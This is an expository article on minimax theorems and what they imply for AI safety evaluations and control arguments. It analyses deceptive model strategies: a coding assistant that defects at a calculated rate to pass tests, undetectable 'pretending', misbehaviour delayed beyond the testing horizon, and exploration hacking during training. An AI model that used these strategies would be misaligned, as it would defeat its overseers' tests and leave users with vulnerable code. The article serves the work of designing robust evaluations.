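# When games between an evaluator and an AI model have no minimax value

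## What it means for a game to have a value

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as two-handed poker, a penalty kick, or a search for something an opponent has hidden, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every such game with finitely many strategies has a value, a single number that each player can secure on average whatever the other does. Later mathematicians extended this result, the minimax theorem, to many games with infinitely many strategies, and found other infinite games that have no value.

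The theory bears on AI safety because much AI testing resembles a contest of this kind. The evaluator is the player who tests, judges or monitors the AI system, called the model, and tries to maximise a payoff that the model is treated as trying to minimise. The model need not have intentions. An evaluator that wants a guarantee has to plan for the worst behaviour the model could show, and a minimising opponent is the standard way to represent that behaviour.

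### An inspection with two areas

Suppose a system has two areas, A and B. The model hides one flaw in one of them, the evaluator has time to check only one area, and neither sees the other's choice before choosing. If the evaluator checks the right area, it finds the flaw and loses nothing. If it misses the flaw, it loses 3 when the flaw is in area A and 1 when it is in area B.

| Evaluator's payoff | Model hides the flaw in A | Model hides the flaw in B |
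|---|---|---|
| Evaluator checks A | 0 | −1 |
| Evaluator checks B | −3 | 0 |

One table is enough for both players, since the model's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

Each row and each column is a pure strategy, a complete plan of play with no randomness. Here a plan is a single move, but a table can also represent a long game. Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, defines a strategy as a full set of instructions for every situation in which the player may have to move. Two players could hand their instructions to a referee, who would work out the result without them playing the game. A year of monitoring, with all its contingencies, could therefore in principle be written as one very large table.

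If the evaluator checks A, its worst possible payoff is −1. If it checks B, its worst is −3. The lower value is the most the evaluator can guarantee when the model knows its strategy and replies, so in pure strategies it is −1. The upper value is the lowest payoff the model can limit the evaluator to when the evaluator knows the model's strategy and replies. This is 0, because wherever the model hides the flaw, an evaluator that knows the place will check it and get 0. The gap, the upper value minus the lower, is 1.

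The lower value can never exceed the upper, in this game or any other. Write f(p, q) for the payoff when the evaluator plays p and the model plays q. The worst result of p over all the model's replies is at most f(p, q), because q is one of those replies. The best result any evaluator strategy achieves against q is at least f(p, q), because p is one of those strategies. So

min over q′ of f(p, q′) ≤ f(p, q) ≤ max over p′ of f(p′, q).

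The left side depends only on p and the right side only on q, so the inequality still holds when the evaluator picks the p that maximizes the left side and the model picks the q that minimizes the right side. The resulting numbers are the lower and upper values, which means the lower value is never greater than the upper value. This requires no assumptions about the strategies or payoffs. It formalizes the obvious fact that replying to a known strategy is never worse than having one's own strategy known.

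The argument leaves open whether the two numbers are equal, and in the inspection game they are not. An evaluator that plays safe checks A, so a model that foresees this hides the flaw in B. An evaluator that foresees that checks B, and a model that foresees the check on B hides the flaw in A. No pair of pure strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player gains by changing alone. Nor does either player have a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every strategy of the opponent. For the evaluator, checking A is better than checking B if the flaw is in A and worse if it is in B. An evaluator with time to check both areas would have a dominant strategy and would not need to predict where the model hides the flaw.

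### What mixing achieves

Players may also use mixed strategies, which are random draws among pure strategies. The opponent may know the odds but not the draw. If the evaluator checks A with probability p, its expected payoff is −3(1 − p) when the flaw is in A and −p when the flaw is in B. Raising p increases the first payoff and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 3/4. This guarantees the evaluator an expected payoff of −3/4, which is better than the −1 it could guarantee without randomising.

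Similarly, if the model hides the flaw in A with probability q, the evaluator's expected payoff is −(1 − q) from checking A and −3q from checking B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where both are again −3/4. The evaluator can guarantee itself at least −3/4 and the model can hold it to at most −3/4, so the lower and upper values are equal, and that shared number is the value of the game.

The model uses A, the more damaging area, only one time in four because the evaluator spends most of its checks there. When both play these odds, the flaw escapes through B nine times in sixteen, for a loss of 1, and through A one time in sixteen, for a loss of 3, so the average loss is 12/16. The value is an average, so a single inspection can still end at −3.

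Von Neumann's theorem is that this always works in the finite case. If each player has finitely many pure strategies, and p and q now range over mixed strategies, then

max over p of min over q of f(p, q) = min over q of max over p of f(p, q).

This was not obvious at the time. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, recounts that Émile Borel, who first saw the importance of mixed strategies, tried to prove the equality, failed, and came to doubt it.

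Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, interprets the two sides of the equation as two orders of play. On the left, the evaluator commits first to its odds, and the model, knowing the odds but not the draw, makes its best reply. On the right, the model commits first. Each is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one player commits and the other sees the commitment and makes its best reply. In pure strategies the order matters, because the inspection is worth −1 to the evaluator if it has to announce its check and 0 if it sees where the flaw went. With mixed strategies the inspection is worth −3/4 in either order, so moving second no longer gives an advantage.

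Randomizing helps the evaluator only while the draw stays secret. Suppose the evaluator checks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, and the model learns the result of the draw before it hides the flaw. The evaluator then loses 1 whenever it draws A and 3 whenever it draws B, so its average payoff is −3/2. That is worse than the −1 it would get without randomizing, by announcing that it always checks A.

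Players who can see everything may not need to randomise. Holzman notes that every finite zero-sum game with perfect information, meaning that whoever moves knows all the earlier moves, has a value in pure strategies. The proof works backwards from the final positions. The usual example is chess, given rules that bound its length. The inspection game has a gap because its players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice.

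Of the several proofs of von Neumann's theorem, the one in Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, which goes back to John Nash, shows most clearly where the assumptions come in. We start from any pair of mixed strategies. For each of the evaluator's pure strategies that would do better than the current average, we add the difference to that strategy's weight. We then rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and do the same for the model. In the inspection game, if both players start at even odds, the average payoff is −1. Checking A would earn −1/2 against the model's current odds, a gain of 1/2, so the evaluator's weight on A rises from 1/2 to (1/2 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The model's weight on A also rises to 2/3.

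This adjustment is a continuous map from the set of pairs of mixed strategies to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one pair unchanged. At that pair, no pure strategy gives either player a gain. If one did, every strategy that player uses would have to give a gain too, since the rescaling would otherwise shrink its weight. But those strategies cannot all do better than their own average. So neither player can improve by changing alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the inspection game it is the pair already found, 3/4 and 1/4. The proof does not show how to compute the pair, but Raghavan explains that one can do so by rewriting the game as a linear program.

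Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016) note in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* that any Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game attains the game's value, and that each player's equilibrium strategy gives it the highest payoff it can guarantee. This result does not extend to games that are not zero-sum, where different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs.

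### The conditions for infinite games

Real evaluations often have no natural finite list of strategies. A threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, and a prompt can be of any length. The finite proof relied on three facts that can fail in an infinite game: averages of strategies are themselves strategies, the set of strategies contains its limits, and the payoff does not jump. The general minimax theorems assume versions of these facts, as conditions of convexity, compactness and continuity.

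A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Sets of mixed strategies are always convex, since a lottery between two lotteries is a lottery. The payoff must also be concave in the evaluator's strategy and convex in the model's. It is concave if an average of two evaluator strategies gives a payoff at least as high as the average of their payoffs. Because the model tries to minimize the payoff, its matching condition is convexity, which means that an average of two model strategies gives a payoff no higher than the average of theirs. Expected payoffs meet both conditions because they are linear in each player's probabilities.

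The shape of the payoff function affects which player needs to randomize. In a version of the game that replaces the two areas with a line, the model hides a flaw at a point y between 0 and 1, the evaluator checks a point x, and the evaluator's payoff is −|x − y|, so a near miss is penalized only slightly. This payoff is concave in x, and the evaluator can guarantee at least −1/2 without randomizing, by checking the midpoint. The payoff is not convex in y, and the model has to randomize because an evaluator who knew the flaw's location could check it and get 0. If the model picks each end with probability 1/2, the expected distance from the flaw is 1/2 wherever the evaluator checks, so the value of the game is −1/2.

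Compactness means, roughly, that no sequence of strategies can approach a limit that the set lacks. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a compact set if both ends are included, but not if either is left out. The set of all whole numbers is not compact either, because a sequence of them can increase without bound. Continuity means that small changes in the strategies make only small changes in the payoff.

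Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that if both sets of pure strategies are compact and the payoff is continuous, the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The game therefore has a value, and both players have optimal strategies. The payoff doesn't have to satisfy any convexity condition, because mixing provides the convexity that the proof needs. The proof maps each pair of mixed strategies to the set of pairs that are best replies to it, then shows that some pair belongs to its own set, which means that each strategy in that pair is a best reply to the other. The stretched inspection meets both of Glicksberg's conditions.

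The theorems need less than full continuity. For the evaluator, it is enough that the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the evaluator's strategy, which means that it may jump up at a limit but never down. If a sequence of strategies converges, the payoff at the limit is at least as high as the value the payoffs were approaching. The model benefits from a lower payoff, so it needs lower semicontinuity in its own strategy, which allows jumps down but not up. Jumps that favour the player whose strategy is changing do no harm, because a player that follows a sequence of ever better strategies to its limit will do at least as well there as the sequence suggested.

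Fan's *Minimax Theorems*, a report of December 1952, used semicontinuity to drop most of the other structure. In Fan's theorem, the model's strategy set is compact and the payoff is lower semicontinuous in the model's strategy, while the evaluator's strategies can form any set. The players do not need to be able to average strategies literally. For any two of the evaluator's strategies and any weights, it is enough that some third strategy does at least as well as the weighted average of their payoffs against every model strategy, and similarly for the model. The theorem also holds with the players' roles exchanged.

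Only one player's strategy set needs to be compact, here the model's. Let c be any number below the upper value. Against each of the model's strategies, the evaluator then has a reply that pays more than c. By semicontinuity, the same reply also pays more than c against all nearby strategies. By compactness, finitely many such replies cover everything the model can do. Von Neumann's theorem then shows that the evaluator can guarantee at least c by mixing only these replies. Since this holds for every c below the upper value, the lower and upper values must be equal. Fan remarked that proving an infinite minimax theorem this way essentially reduces it to the finite one.

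Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, weakened the condition on the payoff's shape. A payoff is quasi-concave in the evaluator's strategy if, for every number c, the strategies that pay at least c form a convex set. The payoff can stay flat or jump, but between two strategies it never falls below the lower of their two payoffs. It is quasi-convex in the model's strategy if the strategies that keep the payoff at or below c form a convex set. Sion proved that the lower and upper values are equal if both strategy sets are convex, at least one is compact, and the payoff is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the evaluator's strategy and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the model's. The theorem applies to pure as well as mixed strategies, so if the pure strategies meet these conditions, the game has a value without randomization.

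Sion also showed that the theorem can fail without semicontinuity. In the counterexample, each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the evaluator's number is below 1/2 and the model picks exactly 0, or if the evaluator's number is 1/2 or more and the model picks exactly 1. Otherwise it is 1. The payoff has the required shape and both sets are compact, yet the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1, because whichever player knows the other's number can win. When the model picks 1, the evaluator's payoff drops from 1 to 0 just as its number reaches 1/2, which is the kind of jump that semicontinuity rules out.

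This game has no value in pure strategies, but it does have one in mixed strategies. The evaluator can secure 1/2 by tossing a coin between a low number and a high one, and the model can secure 1/2 by tossing a coin between 0 and 1. Despite the continuum of choices, this is in effect a guessing game with two choices per side. Some discontinuous games have no value even in mixed strategies, and the Sion-Wolfe game is the best known example. Since whether a game has a value can depend on which strategies the players may use, "no value" from here on means no value in mixed strategies.

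In an infinite game, one also has to decide which random draws are allowed. Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions*, proved that a game has a value if both sets of pure strategies are compact, each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in its own strategy, and the payoff is bounded above or below. Each player can also get as close to that value as it likes by drawing from a finite list of pure strategies.

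Mertens reports an example by Harold Kuhn showing that both sets must be compact for this. The evaluator picks a point x between 0 and 1. The model picks a continuous function on that interval, with values between 0 and 1 and an average of 1/2, and the payoff is the function's value at x. The game is like a spot check in which the model has a fixed amount of good behaviour to spread over the interval and the evaluator samples it at one point. If the evaluator draws x uniformly, its expected payoff is exactly 1/2, whatever the function. If it draws from a finite list of points, it cannot guarantee more than 0, because the model can choose a function that is zero at every point on the list and high enough in between to average 1/2. The model can hold the payoff to 1/2 with a constant function. So the game has the value 1/2 if the evaluator can draw from the whole interval, but if it is restricted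 to finite lists, there is a gap of 1/2 between what the evaluator can guarantee and what the model can hold it to. The payoff is continuous and the evaluator's set is compact, but the model's set of functions is not.

### A value that no strategy attains

In an infinite game, a player may have guarantees that approach a number without reaching it. The lower value is then the limit of the evaluator's guarantees rather than the best of them, and the upper value is defined the same way for the model. Mathematicians write sup and inf instead of max and min. The lower and upper values can be equal even when one player has no strategy that achieves that shared value.

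In a variant of the two-area example, the evaluator can check both areas as many times as it likes without reducing its payoff, but each check independently misses a flaw half the time. After n rounds, a flaw in A remains undetected with probability 1/2ⁿ, which gives an expected payoff of −3/2ⁿ. For a flaw in B, the expected payoff is −1/2ⁿ. The payoff the evaluator can guarantee approaches 0 as n grows, so the lower value is 0. No payoff is positive, so the upper value is also 0, and the game has the value 0. But the evaluator has no optimal strategy, because some chance of missing a flaw remains after any number of rounds, even if that number is chosen at random.

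An epsilon-optimal strategy guarantees its player's lower or upper value to within a small error, epsilon. In the example, ten rounds of checking guarantee the evaluator about −0.003, and twenty guarantee about −0.000003. The example also fits Fan's theorem, in which only the player with the compact strategy set is guaranteed to have an optimal strategy. The evaluator's set, the whole numbers, is not compact because it lacks the limiting strategy of checking for ever.

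If a game has a value, an evaluator can choose any error greater than zero and find a strategy that guarantees the value to within that error, even if no strategy achieves it exactly. The guarantee holds however the model plays and whichever side commits first. No such guarantee is possible when the game has no value. In the larger number game, where each player names a whole number and the higher one wins, the evaluator's chance of winning has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, so no error smaller than 1 covers the gap.

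## Which safety claims need a value and which do not

Some safety arguments need the game to have a value, and others hold without one. The difference lies mostly in the order in which a claim mentions the evaluation and the model. The claim that every model strategy is caught by some evaluation is much weaker than the claim that one evaluation catches every strategy. In this section, f(p, q) is the probability that evaluation p catches a model that plays strategy q, and the evaluator's payoff is that probability. Four kinds of claim about this game have different requirements.

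| Claim | What it asserts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guarantee | One evaluation catches every model strategy with probability at least c | A lower value of at least c |
| Case-by-case guarantee | For every model strategy, some evaluation catches it with probability at least c | An upper value of at least c |
| Equilibrium claim | The outcome is safe when neither player can gain by changing alone | An equilibrium, for the payoffs the players really have |
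| Training claim | Training brings the players to that equilibrium | A further result about learning |

An evaluator that can prove a uniform guarantee of 90% doesn't need to know whether the game has a value. If the upper value is 95%, the game may or may not have a value, but the guarantee holds either way. The upper value only means that no evaluation could guarantee more than 95%.

A case-by-case guarantee bounds only the upper value, because the evaluation that works may depend on the model's strategy, which the evaluator does not know when it chooses. The guarantee must also cover the model's mixed strategies. Suppose a model can hide a flaw in any of 100 areas and the evaluator can check only one. If the guarantee covered only fixed hiding places, it would be 100%, since checking the right area always finds the flaw. But if the model picks an area uniformly at random, any single check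 has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, so the upper value is 1%.

An equilibrium claim needs the upper and lower values to be equal or nearly equal. Suppose neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Then the payoff f(p, q) is within ε of the best the evaluator could do against q, so it is at least the upper value minus ε. It is also within ε of the lowest payoff the model could impose on p, so it is at most the lower value plus ε. The gap between the two values is therefore at most 2ε. In a game with a gap of 1, for example, no pair of strategies puts both players within 0.4 of their best-reply payoffs. Wald (1950) concluded in *Statistical Decision Functions* that in a game without a value, whatever the two players choose, at least one of them could do better by finding out the other's strategy.

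### Exchanging the quantifiers

Evaluators usually want a uniform guarantee and often have evidence for something closer to a case-by-case one. A minimax theorem licenses the step between them, in this form:

1. Against every mixed strategy of the model, some test catches the model with probability at least v.
2. The game has a value.
3. Therefore, for any error ε greater than zero, one randomised set of tests catches every strategy of the model with probability at least v − ε.

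By the first premise, the evaluator's best reply to any model strategy earns at least v, so the upper value is at least v. By the second premise, the lower value equals the upper value, so it is also at least v. The evaluator can guarantee payoffs arbitrarily close to the lower value, so for any ε > 0 some mixed strategy guarantees at least v − ε. If the evaluator has an optimal strategy, that strategy guarantees at least v.

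The conclusion fails without the second premise. In the larger number game, the first premise holds for every v below 1, but the lower value is 0. The step can also fail because the evaluator cannot randomise freely. In Kuhn's spot-check game, for each model strategy there is a test that earns at least 1/2 against it, but an evaluator restricted to finite lists of test points can guarantee nothing.

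When the game is finite, the randomised set of tests can be small. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young proved that if the model has N pure strategies, the evaluator can come within ε of the value by drawing at random from a list of about ln(N)/(2ε²) tests. For an error of 0.1, that is 691 tests if the model has a million strategies and 1,037 if it has a billion.

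The argument builds the list by drawing k tests independently from the evaluator's optimal strategy. If the game's value is v, then on average at least a share v of the tests catches any given model strategy. The chance that the share is v − ε or lower is at most e^(−2kε²). With N model strategies, this chance is below 1/N once k exceeds ln(N)/(2ε²). The expected number of model strategies with such a low share is then less than one, so some list must exist for which more than a share v − ε of the tests catches each model strategy.

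An evaluator needs even fewer tests if it can run the whole list against a model whose strategy stays fixed. If every test gives a definite result and the value is 1/2, k independently drawn tests all miss a given strategy with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. So for a million strategies, there is some list of 20 tests in which every strategy is caught by at least one test. Both bounds grow slowly with the number of strategies, N, and neither gives a finite list when the model has infinitely many.

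Patching attacks one at a time provides much less than the argument requires. A red team, playing the attacker, finds an attack, the evaluator adds a test that catches it, and they repeat. After n rounds the evaluator has a test for each of n attacks, which is evidence for a case-by-case guarantee, but only against those attacks. If the model had no other attacks, running every test would catch it, and running one at random would catch it with probability at least 1/n. But successfully patching attacks does not establish that the model has no others. In the larger number game, the evaluator can always patch the latest attack with a test that also beats every earlier one, yet the lower value never rises above zero.

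### Programs against inputs

Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao derived from von Neumann's theorem in 1977, is a sound version of the exchange. Suppose the model chooses a program and the evaluator chooses an input, and the payoff is the resources the program uses or its chance of error. The premise is that every randomised program within a given resource limit errs with probability at least v on some input, which may differ between programs. The conclusion is that a single distribution of inputs makes every such program err with probability at least v. *On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle* states that this step is valid when only finitely many deterministic programs fall within each resource limit.

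Most applications of Yao's principle run in the opposite direction and need no minimax theorem. A researcher shows that one distribution of inputs is hard for every program and infers that each randomised program does badly on some input. This step from a uniform guarantee to a case-by-case one is always valid, and *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (2015) notes that the proof only changes the order of a summation.

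Lipton and Young's own application shows what the harder direction requires. They consider circuits, which are programs for inputs of one fixed length, that answer a yes-or-no question about strings of n bits. Let C be the size of the smallest circuit that answers correctly on every string. They proved that, for large enough n and any size s up to C/(27n), there is a single list of 9s test strings on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth wrong.

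The case-by-case premise comes from an argument about majority votes. Suppose some random mixture of small circuits did noticeably better than a coin toss on every string. A majority vote among a moderate number of circuits drawn from that mixture would then be right on every string, and the combined circuit would be smaller than C, which is impossible. So every mixture must do little better than chance on some string. To use the exchange, an evaluator of an AI system likewise needs an argument that covers mixtures of behaviours as well as each behaviour alone.

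The resulting tests may also suit only one accuracy threshold. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, point out that the hard distribution depends on the error level the researcher chose beforehand. A distribution on which it is hard to be right two times in three may be easy for a program that only has to do slightly better than chance, for instance because the distribution occasionally includes a very easy input. Ben-David and Blais proved that for many kinds of computation a single distribution is hard at every error level. To do this, they used Sion's minimax theorem to derive a new one for the ratio between the resources a program uses and its score.

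### Experimenters against Nature

Wald applied game theory to statistics. An experimenter chooses a rule for turning data into a decision, and Nature chooses the distribution the data come from. The experimenter wants to keep the risk low, meaning the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of the experiment. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector tests a sample from a batch of manufactured units, an unknown share of which are defective, and then accepts or rejects the batch.

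A mixed strategy for Nature is a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths. The inspector has a best sampling plan for each prior, which is a case-by-case guarantee. When the game has a value, the inspector also has a single plan, or a sequence of ever better ones, whose risk stays near the same level whatever the share of defects. Statisticians call such a plan minimax. They call a prior least favourable if it makes the inspector's lowest achievable risk as high as possible.

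The equality holds whenever the set of possible truths is finite. Statistical problems often have infinitely many possible truths, and Wald (1949), in an earlier paper also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, noted that even ordinary problems of this kind can violate the usual conditions. The set of normal distributions with variance 1 is not compact, because the mean can be any number, although limiting the mean to a closed and bounded range usually makes the set compact. A loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one is discontinuous when the question is whether the mean is exactly zero. Wald found weaker conditions that cover most such problems.

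The conditions that guarantee a value cannot all be dropped. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, repeat a textbook example of a game without a value, which is in effect the larger number game. They also show that the gap between the upper and lower values always closes if Nature may use priors with infinitesimal probabilities. These priors give Nature more strategies, which brings the upper value down to the lower one but leaves the experimenter's guarantee unchanged.

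Careful users check the conditions before they make the exchange. For example, *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), on how to value data collection, shows that its setting satisfies Wald's seven assumptions before using his theorems to obtain a minimax strategy and a least favourable prior.

### When the model is not an opponent

Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk. An AI model may not aim to maximize the evaluator's risk either, since it may have no goals, or goals that only partly conflict with the evaluator's. A uniform guarantee holds regardless of the model's goals. If an evaluation catches every strategy in the model's set with probability at least c, it has at least that chance of catching whichever one the model follows. The exchange of quantifiers does not depend on the model's goals either, because its premises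 and conclusion concern only the evaluator's payoff. Control evaluations use a hostile player to bound what a model could do, whatever its goals. A red team plays an untrustworthy model, and a blue team designs the safeguards.

An evaluator who plans for the worst can do worse than one who knows the model's strategy. In the two-area inspection, an evaluator who knew that the model always hid its flaw in area A would check A and lose nothing, while the cautious strategy guarantees only −3/4.

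Equilibrium claims do depend on the model's payoffs. Suppose the evaluator in that inspection believes that the model gains 1 from an undetected flaw in either area, while the evaluator still loses 3 for a flaw missed in A and 1 for a flaw missed in B. The game is then no longer zero-sum. At its equilibrium, the evaluator checks each area half the time, the model hides the flaw in A a quarter of the time, and the evaluator's average payoff is −3/4. That equals the value of the zero-sum game, so the two analyses appear to agree.

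If the model's gain from a flaw in A is instead 1.1, it prefers A every time against even odds, and the evaluator's average payoff falls to −3/2. The zero-sum odds, 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B, would have kept that payoff at −3/4 under either set of gains. An evaluator that plays an equilibrium strategy is safe only if it has the model's payoffs right or if the strategy also has a worst-case guarantee.

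Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse a coding assistant in which the dependence is far sharper. A company runs 1,000 tests and then uses the assistant 10,000 times, but only if no test has exposed a defection, meaning deliberately insecure code. The assistant cannot tell tests from real use, so it defects with one fixed probability throughout. A misaligned assistant gets 1 for each defection in real use, u for each time it complies there, and 0 if the company rejects it. Its best probability of defecting is

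1 − (1/(1 − u)) × (1000/1001),

or zero when that expression is negative. If u is 0, the assistant defects about once in 1,000 tasks, passes the tests 37% of the time, and then produces about ten vulnerabilities. If u is 0.001, the formula gives no defections at all. If u is −0.001, the rate doubles to about one in 500. The assistant then passes only 14% of the time but produces about 20 vulnerabilities when it does. A safety case that predicts how often such an assistant will pass thus rests on the third decimal place of a payoff that nobody can measure.

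The same model also gives a uniform guarantee. If the assistant defects with probability d, the expected number of vulnerabilities in use is 10,000 × d × (1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰. The maximum is about 3.7, at d = 1/1001. The company can rely on this bound without knowing u.

The ceiling does depend on what the assistant can do. Kovařík and colleagues add an action they call pretending, which serves the assistant's aims and which the evaluator cannot distinguish from compliance. A misaligned assistant would then have no reason to comply, and no number of tests would expose its pretending. A worst-case guarantee therefore holds whatever the assistant's motives are, but only for the strategies the evaluator included in the game.

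*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares two versions of a statistician's game against Nature. In one, Nature maximises the statistician's loss, and in the other it maximises regret, the shortfall from the best decision for the true state. The two payoffs differ only by a term that the statistician cannot influence, so the best reply to any fixed prior is the same in both. But that term can change which prior Nature would choose, so the choice between loss and regret can change which rule is minimax.

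### From equilibrium to training

Even if a safe equilibrium exists, a developer has to show that training found it, which the existence proofs do not establish.

The best-known positive result is that if both players of a finite zero-sum game use no-regret learning, their strategies averaged over time converge to an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by sticking to the best single strategy in hindsight, and a no-regret method shrinks the average regret per round to zero. The strategies in individual rounds may keep oscillating, which *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) attributes partly to the randomness of the moves the players draw. An evaluator in the two-area inspection could average the right odds, three checks of A to one of B, and still be checking only B when training stops. If it kept that final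 strategy, it would guarantee itself only −3. It could instead draw one of its past strategies at random, which recovers the average. That protects the evaluator but doesn't establish how the final version of the model behaves.

The result about averages may not hold when payoffs change over time. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) shows that the time average can fail to converge even in the simplest games whose payoffs vary on a regular cycle, such as daily or seasonally, while the equilibrium stays fixed.

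Neural networks add another kind of difficulty because expected payoffs, though linear in a player's probabilities, are generally neither concave nor convex in a network's weights, which training adjusts. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding even a local solution to a min-max problem of this kind is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria of general games, and nobody knows a fast method for its hardest problems.

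*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then removed the dependence on unproved assumptions about complexity. It considers algorithms that learn about the payoff only by asking for its value and slope at chosen points, and that seek only a point where neither player can improve at more than a small rate by moving slightly. Any such algorithm that always finds one needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if the permitted error shrinks only moderately as dimensions are added. For a single player minimising a smooth function, the number of queries needed to find a comparable point grows only with the square of the accuracy required. These are worst-case results, so a particular training game may be much easier, but a developer who relies on that has to give a reason for expecting it.

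*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) concerns a model trained by debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides the winner. It separates the claim that equilibrium play is mostly honest from the claim that training reached an approximate equilibrium. The second claim requires that models capable of equilibrium play exist within realistic limits on computation, that training settled at a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is close to a global one.

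A proof could establish that such models exist, and diminishing returns are evidence that training has settled. The step from local to global has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues cite fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as tables, but acknowledge that their game is too large to write out this way. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain rewarding strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Returns would level off in that case too, so a flat training curve cannot rule out exploration hacking. They propose several ways to test whether a model is forgoing reward, but write that no one yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap in the argument.

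## Infinite strategy sets and the larger number game

In the larger number game, the evaluator and the model each name a positive integer without seeing the other's choice. The larger number wins, and ties go to the evaluator. The payoff is 1 if the evaluator wins and 0 if it loses, so the expected payoff is the evaluator's chance of winning. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, trace the game to a 1945 paper by Wald, whose version counts equal numbers as a draw.

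| Evaluator's payoff | Model names 1 | Model names 2 | Model names 3 | Model names 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator names 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Evaluator names 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Evaluator names 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Evaluator names 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

Suppose the evaluator names each number s with probability 2⁻ˢ, so it names 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. It then names 11 or more with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so a model that names 11 loses only once in 1,024 plays. If the evaluator spreads its choices more widely, naming s with probability 1/(s(s + 1)), its chance of naming t or more is 1/t, and large numbers are so common that its average choice is infinite. The model can still do equally well by naming 1,024.

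No other mixed strategy guarantees the evaluator a positive chance of winning. The probabilities of all the integers add up to 1, so the probability of choosing t or more shrinks to zero as t grows. For any ε > 0, the model can therefore name a number that the evaluator matches or exceeds with probability less than ε, so the lower value is 0.

The same argument works with the roles reversed. An evaluator that knows the model's odds can name a number that the model exceeds with probability less than ε, so the upper value is 1. No game with payoffs between 0 and 1 can have a larger gap. The rule for ties makes no difference, because whichever player knows the other's odds can always go higher.

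Fan's theorem requires at least one player's strategy set to be compact, and in the larger number game neither is. The payoff is continuous, because the whole numbers have no limit point at which it could jump.

### Delayed behaviour

The game describes an evaluation in which the evaluator chooses how long to test and the model chooses when to start misbehaving. A test of i steps catches a behaviour that starts at step j only if i is at least j. To evade detection, the model needs only the odds of different test lengths, not the length of the actual test, and a rough estimate of the testing budget may be enough. If tests last 1,000 steps on average, at most one in a hundred can reach step 100,000, so a behaviour that starts there goes undetected at least 99% of the time.

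HP printers have behaved this way. They accepted third-party ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update. Kovařík and colleagues report that the printers were programmed to wait several months after the update before rejecting cartridges, to make detection less likely. A test that ended within those months would have found nothing wrong. People designed this delay, but an evaluator would face the same problem if a delay emerged from training.

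A game against a single printer with a fixed delay has a value, since a long enough test would catch the printer. The gap arises when the evaluator has to choose its test against every possible delay. The game also assumes that no test can reveal a behaviour before it starts. If the trigger were a date on the printer's clock, an evaluator could set the clock forward and see the rejection in an afternoon. The game puts no limit on the length of a test or a delay, although real evaluations limit both.

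### The only obstruction in win-lose games

Delay is one of the ways an evaluation can have the structure of the larger number game. Holzman proved that in win-lose games, where every payoff is 1 or 0, every failure of the minimax theorem comes from this structure.

Holzman's theorem is that a win-lose game and all its subgames have a value exactly when none of them is a copy of the larger number game. A subgame is the game that remains after deleting any of either player's pure strategies. A copy of the larger number game consists of an infinite sequence of tests and an infinite sequence of behaviours, in which test i catches behaviour j exactly when i is at least j.

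One direction is immediate, since a copy is itself a subgame without a value. To prove the other, Holzman writes each test as a row of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each behaviour. A sequence of rows may approach a limiting row that belongs to no actual test. Adding these limiting rows makes the evaluator's set compact, and some mixture of rows then guarantees the upper value of the original game. Holzman then shows that if the game contains no copy, the evaluator can do almost as well as any limiting row by mixing actual tests. This step fails in the larger number game. The rows 1000…, 1100…, 1110… and so on approach a row of all 1s, which would catch every behaviour, and no mixture of actual tests comes close to it.

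The theorem has to refer to subgames because strategies outside the copy may give the full game a value. Holzman calls a game "totally minimax" if it still has a value after any deletion of pure strategies. This matters to an evaluator, who may have to drop tests that prove too expensive.

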